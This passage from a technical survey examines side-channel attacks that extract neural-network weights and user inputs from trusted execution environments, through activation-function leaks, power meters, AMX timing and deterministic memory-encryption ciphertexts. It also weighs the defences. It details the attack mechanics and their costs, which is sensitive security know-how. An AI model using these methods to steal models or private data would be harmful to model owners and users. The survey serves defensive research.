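| 20 | 0.0080 | 4.5 | 0.070 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 0.00054 | 0.26 | 0.0021 | 0.024 |
| 30 | 0.00039 | 0.15 | 0.000041 | 0.00045 |
| 55 | 0.00042 | 0.15 | 0.000032 | 0.00035 |

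Spielman and colleagues describe the first figure, 0.0080, as an average error below 1%, so the errors are presumably fractions of the true value. They base their claim that about 20 queries per weight are enough on this average. But if the errors are fractions, the worst estimate at 20 steps was wrong by 450%, and the average error for the two-input network was still 7%. Both averages were well below 1% at 25 steps.

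The largest error for the 11-input network stayed at about 15% even after 55 steps. The researchers suspect that rounding causes errors when a neuron has very small weights. These errors may matter less than they appear to, because a large percentage error in a weight close to zero can have almost no effect on the output.

### Which libraries leak

Spielman and colleagues then examined how several machine-learning libraries compute common activation functions, looking for instructions or memory accesses that depend on the input. They did not attack every library. In the table, glibc is the standard C library on Linux.

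| Build | ReLU | Exponential | Sigmoid | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow for microcontrollers, SGX library, unoptimised | leaks | leaks | leaks | leaks |
| The same, optimised for size | safe | leaks | leaks | leaks |
| TensorFlow for microcontrollers, glibc, optimised for size | safe | leaks | leaks | leaks |
| TensorFlow Lite, glibc | safe | leaks | safe | safe |
| Full TensorFlow on a CPU, glibc | safe | safe | safe | safe |
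| PyTorch, glibc | safe | not applicable | leaks | safe on some processors |

The entry for the exponential in full TensorFlow is doubtful. Spielman and colleagues mark the function as safe, but they also write that it calls glibc directly and that glibc's exponential depends heavily on its input.

The larger libraries leak less because they use vector instructions, which process several numbers at once and work best without branches. Developers adopted these for speed, so the protection is accidental. PyTorch's softmax, for instance, checks whether the processor supports vector instructions before using them. An enclave normally has to get that information from the host, so a malicious host could claim that the processor lacks support and make the library use the version that leaks.

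Leakage also depends on the compiler. With the usual setting for small programs, it translated ReLU into a safe conditional move. Without optimisation, it produced a jump that changed the instruction count by one, which a host can detect by single-stepping the enclave. Developers can write activation functions without branches, but the survey suggests that few had considered the need to.

### Why deeper layers are harder

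The attack depends on the attacker setting a neuron's inputs. Neurons in the second layer receive the outputs of the first, so the attacker has to work backwards through the weights already recovered. Suppose the neuron with w = 2 and b = −0.8 uses sigmoid, and the attacker wants it to pass 0.9 to the next layer. Sigmoid returns 0.9 when its input is about 2.2, so the attacker sends x = (2.2 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 1.5. For a whole layer, with the inputs written as a row, Spielman and colleagues give the general form as

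input = (activation⁻¹(target) − b) × W⁻¹

where activation⁻¹ reverses the activation function and W⁻¹ reverses the multiplication by the weights.

Such a reversal is often impossible. In the insurance network, 11 inputs feed 100 neurons, so the attacker cannot set all 100 outputs independently. ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so the original number cannot be recovered. Sigmoid outputs only numbers between 0 and 1, so a neuron with four sigmoid inputs and weights below 1 has a sum of at most 4 plus its bias, which will normally not reach 16.62, let alone 88.72.

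The attacker can still use the thresholds that `expf` has near zero, such as those at roughly ±0.35 and ±1.04. In the multiplication network, the researchers found 35 combinations of inputs that put the first neuron of the second layer exactly on such a threshold. They could not determine the neuron's weights from these, although five equations should have been enough for its four weights and bias. `expf` runs the same number of instructions for 0.35 as for −0.35, so a neuron with all its signs reversed would have produced the same trace.

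They suggest copying the recovered first layer into a new network and training the other layers on the victim's answers. This requires access to those answers and yields a functional copy of the deeper layers. They expect it to work well for image networks, which they say have many of their parameters in the early layers. In LeNet, however, the first layer usually has 156 parameters (six filters of 25 weights each, plus six biases) out of tens of thousands.

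### How the cost grows with the first layer

For the first layer, Spielman and colleagues give the number of queries, apart from calibration, as

Q = P × N × S

where P is the number of unknowns per neuron, N the number of neurons and S the number of bisection steps. The insurance network needs 12 × 100 × 20 = 24,000 queries at 20 steps and 66,000 at 55. The published log records 1,439 runs in 953 seconds, or about 0.66 seconds per run, so the full attack would take between four and a half and twelve hours.

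The researchers did not measure anything larger, but their formula can be used to estimate the time needed. A layer of 128 neurons that reads a black-and-white image of 28 × 28 pixels has 785 unknowns per neuron and would need about two million queries at 20 steps. At 0.66 seconds each, these would take 15 days. The attack would probably take longer in practice, because a larger network takes longer to run and to single-step. A limit on queries per customer would slow it further.

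The formula does not predict the error. After 55 steps, the average error was about 13 times higher with 11 inputs than with two, and the largest error was about 400 times higher. The two networks also differed in their activation functions and thresholds, so the number of inputs may not be the only cause. Adding three equations per neuron reduced the largest error by 28% at 25 steps, but each equation requires another bisection. Nobody has shown how accurate the method would be with hundreds of inputs.

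### Reading ReLU through the power meter

ReLU changes its behaviour only at zero, so it reveals less than an exponential even when the host can see the change. The neuron with w = 2 and b = −0.8 switches on at x = 0.4, but so does a neuron with w = 1 and b = −0.4. The attacker therefore learns the ratio of the weight to the bias but not the size of either.

Zhang, Ding and Fei, in *Deep-learning Model Extraction through Software-based Power Side-channel*, got further by combining the switching points with the network's numerical output. As long as no ReLU neuron switches on or off, the output changes linearly with the input. The attacker measures the slope by raising one input slightly, then looks for two nearby inputs between which exactly one neuron switches. The difference between the slopes on the two sides comes from that neuron alone.

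For example, suppose a neuron's input weight is 2 and the next layer multiplies its output by 3. When the neuron switches on, the slope rises from 0 to 6. Weights of 1 and 6 would give the same result, so the attacker learns only the product. This ambiguity doesn't stop the attacker from copying the model, because multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves every output of the model unchanged. The attack recovers each neuron's weights only up to such a factor, although the survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) credits it with recovering a model's complete parameters.

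Mathematical attacks on the query interface use similar equations, but they have to work out which neuron switched, which takes a great deal of computation in deep networks. Zhang and colleagues read this from RAPL, Intel's built-in energy meter. The meter updates about every 50 microseconds, far too slowly to register a single ReLU, so the host interrupts the enclave to make it repeat the same instructions, ten million times in this experiment, and compares the total energy with a threshold. With one reading, the attack misclassified 10% of the inactive neurons and 7% of the active ones. Averaging three readings reduced the error to 0.1%.

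Branch-free code does not necessarily prevent this. Darknet's ReLU multiplies each number by 1 or 0 instead of branching, but the energy readings, taken outside an enclave, still differed between the two cases. The ReLU in Intel's oneDNN library does branch. Zhang and colleagues conclude that TensorFlow and PyTorch, which use oneDNN, are vulnerable, but Spielman and colleagues found no value-dependent code in the ReLU of either. The two groups may have examined different versions or different routines.

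Unlike the attack on exponentials, this one recovered weights from every layer. For a network with 40 inputs, three hidden layers and 1,110 parameters, it needed between about 300 and 2,000 queries, compared with roughly 230,000 for the earlier mathematical method. For LeNet-5, which has 44,426 parameters, it needed between about 11,000 and 120,000, and the copy agreed with the original on all 10,000 test images. But some of the counts seem too low. The lowest count for a network with 784 inputs, 32 hidden neurons, one output and 25,120 parameters is about 1,700 queries. Each query returns one number and 32 on-or-off readings, which is not enough information to determine the weights precisely.

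The number of queries is also a poor guide to how long the attack takes. Zhang and colleagues give no running times, but if each repetition takes about 3 microseconds, as in Park and colleagues' single-stepping experiments, one energy reading takes 30 seconds. The network with 1,110 parameters has 40 hidden neurons, so reading each one three times would take an hour per query, and the whole attack would take between two weeks and three months. LeNet-5 applies ReLU more than a thousand times per image. Reading every neuron would take over a day per query and decades in total, so an attacker would have to read only a few neurons per query. Reading them all would also produce about one wrong reading per image, even with an error rate of 0.1%.

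Intel had restricted the meter before this work by Zhang and colleagues appeared, since they cite research from 2021. Intel's *2020.2 IPU* (2020), a November advisory, announced updates to the processor's internal software and the Linux driver. According to Intel (2022), updated processors filter the energy readings when SGX is enabled, and a 2021 revision adds random noise. Zhang and colleagues used a desktop processor that predates these changes and do not mention whether they had installed the updates, so their results do not show that the attack works on an updated machine.

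### Timing differences inside the multiplication

The attacks described so far don't target matrix multiplication, but the time its instructions take may also depend on the weights. Gongye, Fei and Wahl proposed recovering weights from the delays that very small numbers cause on some processors. Spielman and colleagues point out that the proposal assumes an attacker can time each layer precisely enough to measure these delays.

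*THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) describes a different timing effect in Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), a unit in recent Xeon server processors that multiplies small matrices. AMX is faster when the matrices contain zeros. A program with 1,000 AMX multiplications took 54,005 processor cycles on average when none of the numbers were zero, 45,953 when half were, and 38,747 when all were. The researchers suspect that the unit skips zeros to save time and power. They also report that very small numbers do not slow AMX down.

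The attack finds which weights are zero. A non-zero input slows the multiplication only when the matching weight is also non-zero. The attacker sends a random pattern of zero and non-zero inputs, then the opposite pattern, and notes which takes longer. Over many rounds, the slower pattern more often has non-zero inputs at the positions of non-zero weights, so these positions accumulate higher scores. For a single layer with 64 weights, the attack classified 60% correctly after 5 minutes and all of them after 50 minutes. The attacker needs only an ordinary account on the same server and the ability to send queries.

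The attack does not recover the values of the non-zero weights. Ordinary training rarely leaves a weight at exactly zero, so the attack is mainly informative about networks whose owners have removed unimportant weights to save computation. At the measured rate of 77 weights per hour, a million weights would take about a year and a half. In a network with several layers, the attacker would again have no direct control over the inputs to later layers. Dizani and colleagues argue that SGX, which they list among the protections a victim might use, does not change the timing, but they report no experiment inside an enclave.

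Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025), in *GATEBLEED*, did observe AMX delays inside SGX, but these delays do not depend on the values being multiplied. The AMX unit powers down in stages when idle, so its next multiplication can take from 50 to 20,000 cycles, depending on how long it has been unused. An attacker who runs AMX instructions on the same processor core can therefore tell whether the victim has just used the unit. This matters for networks in which the parts to run are selected during inference. In a mixture-of-experts network, which sends each piece of input to one or a few of several subnetworks, the attack identified the chosen subnetwork every time, but it did not recover any weights.

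## What repeated ciphertexts reveal

The argument for relying on the enclave also fails where the host can read encrypted memory, because the ciphertext depends on the numbers a program writes as well as on its instructions, addresses and timing. The host can tell when a value repeats, and neural networks often repeat values.

### How the encryption works

Yuan and colleagues give the formula by which these processors encrypt a block of memory:

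c = P(v ⊕ m) ⊕ m, where m = T(a)

Here v is a 16-byte block of data, a is its address and c is the ciphertext. The function T turns the address into a number m, called the tweak, and P is the AES cipher with a secret key. The symbol ⊕ means XOR, which compares two binary numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ.

For example, suppose the values are three-bit numbers, the tweak at some address is 3, and P turns 6 into 1, 4 into 0 and 3 into 7. If a program writes 5 there, 5 ⊕ 3 = 6, P turns 6 into 1, and the ciphertext is 1 ⊕ 3 = 2. If it writes 7, 7 ⊕ 3 = 4, P turns 4 into 0, and the ciphertext is 0 ⊕ 3 = 3. The host therefore sees the ciphertexts 2, 2, 3, 2 when the program writes 5, 5, 7, 5. At another address, with a tweak of 6, the ciphertext for 5 would be 1 instead.

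The host knows neither P nor the tweak, so it learns only the pattern of these ciphertexts, A, A, B, A. It can tell that the first, second and fourth values were equal and the third was different, but not that the values were 5 and 7.

This kind of encryption is called deterministic, and Yuan and colleagues explain why designers chose it. Programs read memory in no fixed order, so the processor must be able to decrypt each block independently. To make the ciphertext differ each time the same data is written to a block, the processor would have to mix in a changing value, such as a count of the writes to that block, and store that value. Counters for a large memory take up space and slow access. Early SGX processors stored them, but protected only a small area of memory.

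The size of the blocks limits what the host can learn. A block holds four 32-bit numbers, so its ciphertext repeats only if all four repeat. If half of a layer's outputs are zero and the zeros are scattered at random, about 6% of the blocks (0.5⁴) contain only zeros. If 90% of the outputs are zero, about 66% of the blocks do.

Block boundaries can also help the attacker. AMD warns developers about eight-byte secrets that straddle two blocks, with only the first byte in the first block. If the rest of the first block never changes, that block has only 256 possible ciphertexts, one for each value of the secret byte.

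### Why data-oblivious code does not help

Data-oblivious code still writes values that depend on the secret. *Cipherfix* (Wichelmann et al., 2022) concludes that such code cannot prevent this leak.

AMD's example is a cryptographic routine that goes through a secret key bit by bit and swaps two numbers, A and B, whenever the bit is 1. A careful programmer makes the routine write to both locations whatever the bit is. If the bit is 0, the routine writes the old values back and both ciphertexts stay the same, but if the bit is 1, both change. A host that compares the ciphertexts before and after each step can therefore recover the key.

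ReLU has the same weakness when it overwrites its input. Suppose a block contains 2, 1, 3 and 4. A branch-free ReLU writes the same four numbers back, so the ciphertext does not change. If the second number is −1, ReLU replaces it with 0 and the ciphertext changes. The conditional move that protects ReLU against page faults and instruction counting does not hide this. To interpret an unchanged ciphertext, the host must also know that a write took place, which it can learn by blocking writes to the page or by single-stepping.

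### Why neural networks repeat values

Repeats are common in cryptographic keys, which consist of zeros and ones. A network's intermediate results are 32-bit floating-point numbers, so two of them are very unlikely to match by chance. Yuan and colleagues found that the repeats that do occur come mainly from non-linear functions, which turn many different inputs into the same output. ReLU turns all negative numbers into 0, and TensorFlow's sigmoid turns all inputs above 16.62 into 1. Softmax maps numbers of any size into the range from 0 to 1, where limited precision makes some of them equal.

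Zeros in one layer then cause repeats in the next. Matrix multiplication adds one product at a time to a running sum. If the sum is 1.2 and the next input is zero, the product is zero whatever the weight, and the program writes 1.2 again. Rounding can have the same effect, since adding 0.00001 to 1,000 in 32-bit arithmetic gives 1,000. Yuan and colleagues single out `cascade_sum`, a function that adds numbers in pairs and that many types of layer call. How much such sums reveal depends on the library, because a sum that stays in a register until it is complete produces no intermediate ciphertexts.

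The weights hardly ever repeat in this way, because the program loads them before inference and doesn't write them again. The trace consists of intermediate results, which depend on both the weights and the input, and it reveals only part of each. Even so, Yuan and colleagues have used such traces to generate working copies of weights in *HyperTheft* and to reconstruct users' inputs in *CipherSteal*.

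### From repeats to actual values

*CIPHERLEAKS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the ciphertext side channel with an attack on saved registers. Whenever the host interrupts a confidential virtual machine, the processor saves the machine's registers to a fixed place in memory. Using a dictionary of register values and their ciphertexts, the researchers broke RSA and ECDSA, two standard cryptographic methods, in the widely used OpenSSL library, even though its developers had written the code to resist side channels.

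AMD rated the flaw as medium severity. Its remedy was to combine the registers with a new random value before each save, so that equal contents no longer give equal ciphertexts. Yuan and colleagues write that vendors did not adopt this kind of randomisation because of its cost, but AMD's guidance describes it as a feature of SEV-SNP. The randomisation covers only the registers. Li, Wilke and colleagues argue in *A Systematic Look at Ciphertext Side Channels on AMD SEV-SNP* that the same leak affects any page of memory, including pages that hold ordinary program data.

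#### Finding the zeros

Comparing ciphertexts at different addresses normally doesn't reveal whether the plaintexts match, because the tweaks differ. *Relocate-Vote*, by Yan, Huang and colleagues, makes the comparison informative by using a command that cloud providers use to manage memory. On SEV-SNP, the hypervisor can ask AMD's security processor to move a page of a virtual machine to another physical location, where it is encrypted again with the tweaks of the new address. A malicious hypervisor can move many pages to the same location, one after another, and compare their ciphertexts there.

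Zero is usually the most common value in memory, so the most frequent ciphertext in each position is almost certainly an encrypted zero. The researchers sampled 4,096 pages out of every million, which took about eight seconds. The hypervisor could then move any other page to the same location and see which of its 256 blocks contained only zeros. This works on data already in memory, even if the program never writes to it again.

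The method was applied to a 13-billion-parameter language model, a version of Meta's Llama 2 that uses ReLU to save computation. For each token (a word or part of a word), a layer of this model produces 13,824 ReLU outputs, stored in 3,456 blocks of four. The host learns whether each block is entirely zero. ReLU leaves a block unchanged both when all four numbers are positive and when all four are already zero, but the host can distinguish these cases because it knows what an encrypted block of zeros looks like.

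Every prompt in the test asked for the latitude and longitude of a place. Yan, Huang and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on the patterns from 31,668 place names and tested it on another 7,917. The statistical model accounted for 80% of the variation in the coordinates when it used patterns from a layer 60% of the way through the network. Earlier researchers with full access to a model's internal values had reached about 90%. The predictions usually fell on the right continent, so the attacker lost surprisingly little information to the blurring from four-number blocks.

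This evidence about chatbots is limited. The researchers produced the 39,585 patterns by running the model themselves and grouping its outputs in fours to imitate the attacker's view, not by attacking a virtual machine. The prompts all had the same wording, and the attack estimated one property of the place name without recovering the name. The attack also needs a model whose activation function often outputs exactly zero, and the original Llama 2 uses SiLU, a smoother function that rarely does.

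In another experiment, the same researchers did attack a running virtual machine, where a program was converting a CT scan of a head into a three-dimensional model. They found about 99% of the small blocks that made up the model and could reconstruct its shape.

#### Testing guesses

Relocate-Vote reveals where a common value occurs. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) used the same command to recover values that occur only once. The hypervisor sends the virtual machine a guess at the secret, for instance in a network packet, and the virtual machine stores the guess in its encrypted memory. The hypervisor records the ciphertext of the page that contains the secret, moves that page away, and moves the page with the guess to the same location. If the ciphertexts match, the guess is correct.

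A 16-byte block has 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many to try. But programs often fill a block one byte at a time. If the attacker interrupts the program after the first byte and knows that the other 15 are still zero, the block has only 256 possible values. The attacker then lets the program write the second byte and repeats the process. Recovering the whole block takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses.

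Linux normally copies data in larger pieces, 96 bytes at a time in the tests. The researchers made the processor copy single bytes by having the hypervisor declare the pages uncacheable. The attacker must also know what the destination contained before the copy. This was often easy because about 82% of the Linux kernel's copies of more than 1,024 bytes went to memory that held only zeros.

Schlüter and colleagues recovered passwords, cryptographic keys and the cookies that identify a website's logged-in users, but did not attack a neural network. In principle, an attacker could use the method to recover the exact values of weights while a program copies them into place, though it would be slow. In Relocate-Vote, moving a page, reading it and moving it back took about 2 milliseconds. If a guess takes about as long, and the attacker needs 128 guesses per byte on average, recovering a four-byte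 weight would take about a second, and a million weights about twelve days. Speed hardly matters for a password, which has only a few bytes.

### Which processors are exposed

Whether a processor's ciphertexts repeat is a separate question from whether the host's software can read them. The following table combines descriptions by Yuan and colleagues and by Yan, Huang and colleagues, except for the last entry for SGX, which comes from Park and colleagues.

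| Processor feature | Do ciphertexts repeat? | Can the host's software read them? |
|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP, up to fourth-generation EPYC | yes | yes |
| AMD SEV-SNP, fifth-generation EPYC | yes | yes, unless ciphertext hiding is on |
| Intel TDX | yes | no |
| Arm CCA | yes | no |
| Intel SGX on Ice Lake server chips | yes | no |

Giner, Neela and Gruss note in *Cohere+Reload* that AMD's hypervisors use this access, for example, to move a virtual machine to another server. When Yan, Huang and colleagues wrote their paper in 2025, hosts could read the ciphertext of SEV-SNP machines at Amazon, Microsoft and Google. TDX also has a command for moving pages, but the hypervisor cannot read the resulting ciphertext, so the published versions of Relocate-Vote and Heracles do not work there.

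Preventing software from reading the ciphertext does not stop an attacker with physical access to the machine. Such an attacker can record the signals passing through an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket. *CipherGuard* (2025) notes that any enclave with deterministic encryption is open to this kind of snooping. Yuan and colleagues add that an attacker may reach the ciphertext through devices that access memory directly, or by reading the memory chips after a cold restart.

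Three research projects published in 2025 built interposers for enclave servers. WireTap read ciphertexts from SGX machines with DDR4 memory and used the repeats to recover a cryptographic key. TEE.fail did the same with DDR5, the newer memory that TDX servers use. Battering RAM redirected memory accesses to other addresses instead of only recording them. These projects targeted keys rather than neural networks, which would be harder to observe this way. An interposer captures only data that leaves the processor, so if a program updates a running sum ten times in the cache, only the last value may reach the memory module. To get a fuller trace, the attacker would have to keep forcing data out of the cache.

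AMD acknowledges in its guidance that someone who monitors the memory bus could exploit repeated ciphertexts. However, Shen and Qin (2026) observe in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that the standard security model for confidential computing leaves out physical attacks. For an owner who rents a TDX or SGX server, the ciphertext channel therefore matters mainly if the attacker might be the provider's own staff or anyone else who can open the machine.

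### Hiding the ciphertext

AMD's main hardware remedy, ciphertext hiding, prevents the hypervisor from reading a guest's encrypted memory. AMD says in its *SNPeek* bulletin that it introduced the feature with Zen 5, the processor design behind fifth-generation EPYC. Since every software attack in this section involves reading ciphertext, the feature should stop them all, but not attacks that use interposers.

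According to Yan, Huang and colleagues, the protection requires server memory that supports an optional mode called DDR-BF. The cloud provider must also configure the machine, and the customer must request the protection when the virtual machine starts. Schlüter and colleagues could not turn it on with their own Zen 5 processors because the hardware, firmware or BIOS did not support it, so they give no figure for its effect on speed.

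An update can't add the feature to older processors, but AMD can restrict the commands that move pages. Both research groups reported their attacks in January 2025, and AMD published a specification with such a restriction in May. It told Schlüter and colleagues that the restriction was a new feature, not a response to their report. Heracles and Relocate-Vote don't work as published without page moves. The restriction leaves the provider less free to rearrange memory among its customers, and the host can still compare successive ciphertexts at the same address.

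### Changing what the program writes

Developers can also make the values differ each time. AMD's guidance suggests several ways:

- **Padding** puts a random number or a counter next to the secret in the same block. An eight-byte counter leaves room for two 32-bit numbers instead of four, so a network's intermediate results would take twice as much memory.
- **Masking** combines the data with a random value before writing it, and reverses this after reading. With one 16-byte mask for every 128 bytes, the extra memory is only an eighth, but the program needs a new mask for each write and more instructions for each access.
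- **Moving** the result to a different address prevents a direct comparison with the old value. A ReLU that writes to a separate buffer would no longer reveal which blocks it left unchanged. But if the next inference uses the same buffer, the host can compare the two runs.

Applying these measures by hand is laborious, so researchers have built tools to help. *CipherH* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2023) finds the places that need protection. It runs a program and tracks where its secrets go, then analyses each function that handles them to see whether different secrets could produce different patterns of repeated ciphertexts. It found over 200 vulnerable points in three cryptographic libraries. Cipherfix also rewrites compiled programs to mask sensitive data, which is useful when the source code isn't available. CipherGuard adds the protection during compilation.

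These tools suit cryptography better than neural networks. A cryptographic library handles a short key, and only some of its writes depend on that key. In a network, almost every number the program writes during inference depends on the weights, the input or both, so a tool that protects all secret-dependent writes would have to protect nearly all of them. This would add work to the operations that take up most of the running time. Schlüter and colleagues write that earlier defences do not stop Heracles, because they address particular patterns of leakage and leave the ciphertext readable.

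A neural network tolerates small errors, whereas a cryptographic routine fails if a single bit is wrong. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose adding slight random noise to intermediate results before the program writes them. Two consecutive zeros might then be written as 0.0000013 and 0.0000008, which would produce different ciphertexts. They expect the loss of accuracy to be negligible, particularly if the owner trains the network to cope with the noise, but they report no test of the idea. The noise would also turn exact zeros into small non-zero numbers, so a model that skips computation on zeros could no longer do so unless the program first removed the noise.

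Encryption that changes with every write would make all this unnecessary and would also protect against interposers that only record. But it would need the counters that designers left out, which take up more memory as the protected area grows. For example, an eight-byte counter for each 64-byte cache line would add an eighth to the memory in use, or 32 GB on a server with 256 GB of protected data. The processor would also have to fetch the right counter before it could decrypt anything.

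## Working copies of weights, and inputs, generated from ciphertext traces

In *HyperTheft*, Yuan and colleagues used traces of repeated ciphertexts to generate working copies of a network. The copies perform the victim's task but don't have the same weights, which a trace holds far too little information to calculate. In *CipherSteal*, the same researchers reconstructed the images and videos that a network was processing. Both attacks depend on a neural network that the attacker trains beforehand to turn traces into weights or images, so part of the result may come from that training rather than from the victim.

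### What counts as a copy

Many different sets of weights can do the same job. Training a network twice on the same data from different random starting points produces different weights but similar accuracy. Yuan and colleagues illustrated this with 40,000 tiny networks for detecting whether exactly one of two numbers is positive. The networks that were right more than 80% of the time had very different weights.

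A functional copy doesn't have to match the victim model's weights exactly, so it is judged only by its answers, on accuracy and fidelity. Accuracy is how often the copy is right, and fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the victim, including when the victim is wrong. If the victim misclassifies 5 out of 100 X-rays and the copy classifies all 100 correctly, the copy's accuracy is 100% but its fidelity is 95%.

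HyperTheft needs neither queries to the victim model nor its answers. An attacker can also make a functional copy by querying a model and imitating its answers, but the copy works only for the kinds of input that the attacker can send. Someone who has no X-rays of a certain disease cannot use queries to learn how the victim model recognises it. *DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021) combined queries with fragments of the real weights, obtained through faults in memory chips. According to Yuan and colleagues, that method needs the architecture and works only on networks whose weights are stored at reduced precision.

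### Why a trace cannot determine every weight

The host sees repeats among the intermediate results, not among the weights themselves. Suppose a ReLU neuron has weights w₁ and w₂ and a bias b, and the host can tell that the input (2, 3) produced an output of zero. This reveals only that

2w₁ + 3w₂ + b ≤ 0

which infinitely many combinations satisfy. The attacker in HyperTheft knows even less, because the input is secret and, without the architecture, there is no way to tell which neuron a repeat belongs to. Further repeats narrow the choice, but one run does not contain enough of them. Ten million 32-bit weights hold 320 million bits, and a trace of a few million yes-or-no records can supply a few million at most.

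Yuan and colleagues add that an incomplete set of weights may be useless, because one to five wrong values among about ten million can ruin a network. However, that figure comes from attacks that pick the most damaging weights. The same paper cites research in which networks kept working after more than 90% of their weights had become zero. Partial recovery may therefore be more useful than Yuan and colleagues suggest, but the shortage of information remains.

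A trained generator can make up for some of this shortage because most combinations of numbers would not work as weights for any task. If the generator has learned what working weights for a certain type of image look like, the trace only needs enough information to select among them.

### How HyperTheft generates weights

HyperTheft's generator is a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. The attacker needs to know what type of input the victim model accepts, such as chest X-rays, and whether it predicts a class or a number.

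The hypernetwork learns from whole tasks. For example, CIFAR-10 is a public collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each test, two classes belonged to the victim, say cats and trucks, and the attacker had only the other eight, which form 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 pairs. The attacker trains a small network to tell the two classes of each pair apart, and then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a pair, such as dogs and ships, run its network on one picture, such as a dog, and record the trace.
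2. Feed the trace to the hypernetwork, which outputs a set of weights.
3. Put these weights into an empty network and test it on a picture from the same pair. The right answer is "yes" for a dog and "no" for a ship, because the trace came from a dog.
4. Adjust the hypernetwork so that the weights it generates would give a better answer.

The last step updates only the hypernetwork. The attacker could also train the generated weights directly, but that would not help against the real victim, for which the attacker has no images to train on. The hypernetwork therefore has to learn a general mapping from traces to working classifiers.

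The trace itself is a string of ones and zeros. For each memory address, the attacker notes a 1 when a write leaves the ciphertext unchanged and a 0 when it doesn't. Addresses that never show a repeat are dropped, and the remaining strings are joined in the order in which the program first wrote to them. If s is this string, the hypernetwork computes

weights = D(E(s))

where E, the encoder, compresses the trace into just 64 numbers and D, the decoder, expands them into the weights. Each layer of the copy has its own decoder. The narrow middle forces the encoder to discard records that have no bearing on the task.

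At first the researchers tested each generated set of weights on all the training pictures of its pair, but the hypernetwork rarely converged, because improving it for one pair undid what it had learned for another. Testing on one random picture at a time solved this. Training took about seven and a half hours on a single graphics card, and an attacker has to train the hypernetwork only once for each type of input.

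If the victim chooses between two classes or predicts a number, the host records one run and feeds the trace to the hypernetwork, which generates a copy. If the victim has more classes, the host generates a yes-or-no network for each one. For a victim that distinguishes ten animals, the host records a run for each animal and generates ten networks. It then runs all ten on a new picture and picks the animal whose network gives the most confident "yes".

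Ten runs is the minimum, and a passive attacker would usually need more. If customers send the ten animals equally often and in random order, it takes about 29 runs on average before each has appeared. The attacker also cannot see the victim's answers, and Yuan and colleagues do not explain how someone who doesn't know the number of classes would know when the set is complete.

An attacker can produce many copies from one trace by adding a little random noise to the 64 numbers, which gives slightly different weights each time. The attacker can then combine the resulting networks' predictions by vote.

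### How well the copies worked

Yuan and colleagues attacked 17 victim models and generated 500 sets of weights for each. Most victims were image classifiers, including LeNet, ResNet, VGG and the vision transformer (ViT), which uses the same type of layer as language models. The copies were generally simpler than the victims, with three convolutional and two fully connected layers. For ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, the hypernetwork had trained only on pairs from CIFAR-10.

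| Task | Victim | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 2 classes | LeNet, ResNet | 90–95% | 83–89% | 87–91% |
| Handwritten digits, 2 classes | LeNet, ResNet | 94–98% | 84–91% | 86–92% |
| Handwritten digits, 2 classes | ViT | 94–98% | 91–97% | 91–98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 classes | LeNet, ResNet | 90–95% | 77–83% | 78–86% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 classes | ViT | 90–95% | 79–88% | 80–87% |
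| ImageNet, 2 classes | LeNet, ResNet | 90–95% | 77–86% | 78–88% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes, no voting | ResNet | 90–95% | 68–73% | 70–75% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes, 21 votes | ResNet | 90–95% | 91–94% | 93–95% |

The paper summarises these results as a test accuracy of 77% to 97%. That range fits the two-class tasks, but the simplest copies fell below it with ten classes. A deeper copy, with five convolutional and three fully connected layers, reached 76–83% without voting. Voting improved accuracy more than the extra depth did, and voting among 21 copies from the same traces worked about as well as voting among 21 copies from separate runs.

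The ViT results are not comparable with the others because the attacker had to generate only the weights of the attention layers. The whole network was too large for an enclave, so only those layers were secret, and the attacker already had the weights of all the others.

The software that ran the victim network made little difference. Across four versions of PyTorch and programs compiled with Glow, which turns a network into a stand-alone executable, copies of digit classifiers scored 84–94% and copies of CIFAR-10 classifiers 75–83%. Knowing the architecture helped less than Park and colleagues' remark about its benefits might suggest. It hardly changed the two-class results. It raised the ten-class result for ResNet to 77–83%, but the deeper copy had done about as well without that knowledge.

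Most of the traces came from a simulation. SEV-Step, which can trace an AMD virtual machine instruction by instruction, did not work with the firmware the researchers needed, so they recorded memory writes with Intel's Pin, a program-analysis tool. They report that the two tools gave identical traces for the programs both could handle. For ViT they used the tool from CIPHERLEAKS, which is coarser and records only the last writes to each memory page.

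### What an attacker can do with a copy

TEEs are also supposed to prevent attacks that require access to a model's weights. Yuan and colleagues tested whether two of these attacks would work with a copy of the model in place of the original.

The first was membership inference, which tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data. Half of the test images came from the victim's training set, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attack was right 57–66% of the time with a copy and 67–81% of the time with the victim's real weights.

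The second was preparation for a bit-flip attack, which ruins a network by changing a few of its most important weights in memory. About ten changes can be enough, but the attacker has to know where to make them. For this test the copy had the victim's architecture. Of the weights that were critical in the copy, 93–99% were also critical in the victim. The researchers did not flip any bits, and doing so may be harder in an enclave.

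This close match is surprising because reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change what the network does, so two networks with the same function need not have their critical weights in the same positions. Some positions might be critical in every network with this architecture, in which case the attacker would not need a trace. A comparison with an unrelated network of the same architecture would test this, but the paper does not include one.

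### How CipherSteal reconstructs inputs

CipherSteal targets the customer's data. A single repeat usually reflects a whole region of an image, and the network has already discarded details it doesn't need for its task. Yuan and colleagues therefore recover the image in two stages. They first turn the trace into a rough picture, h, containing whatever information survived, and then search for a realistic image that would have produced h.

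They base the second stage on Bayes' theorem. The probability that x was the original image, given the rough picture h, is

p(x | h) = p(h | x) × p(x) ÷ p(h)

Since h is fixed, the attacker can ignore p(h) and look for the x that maximizes p(h | x) × p(x). Here p(h | x) measures how well x fits the rough picture, and p(x) measures how realistic x is. If a face with a hat and a face without one fit equally well, the attack returns whichever is more typical of its training images.

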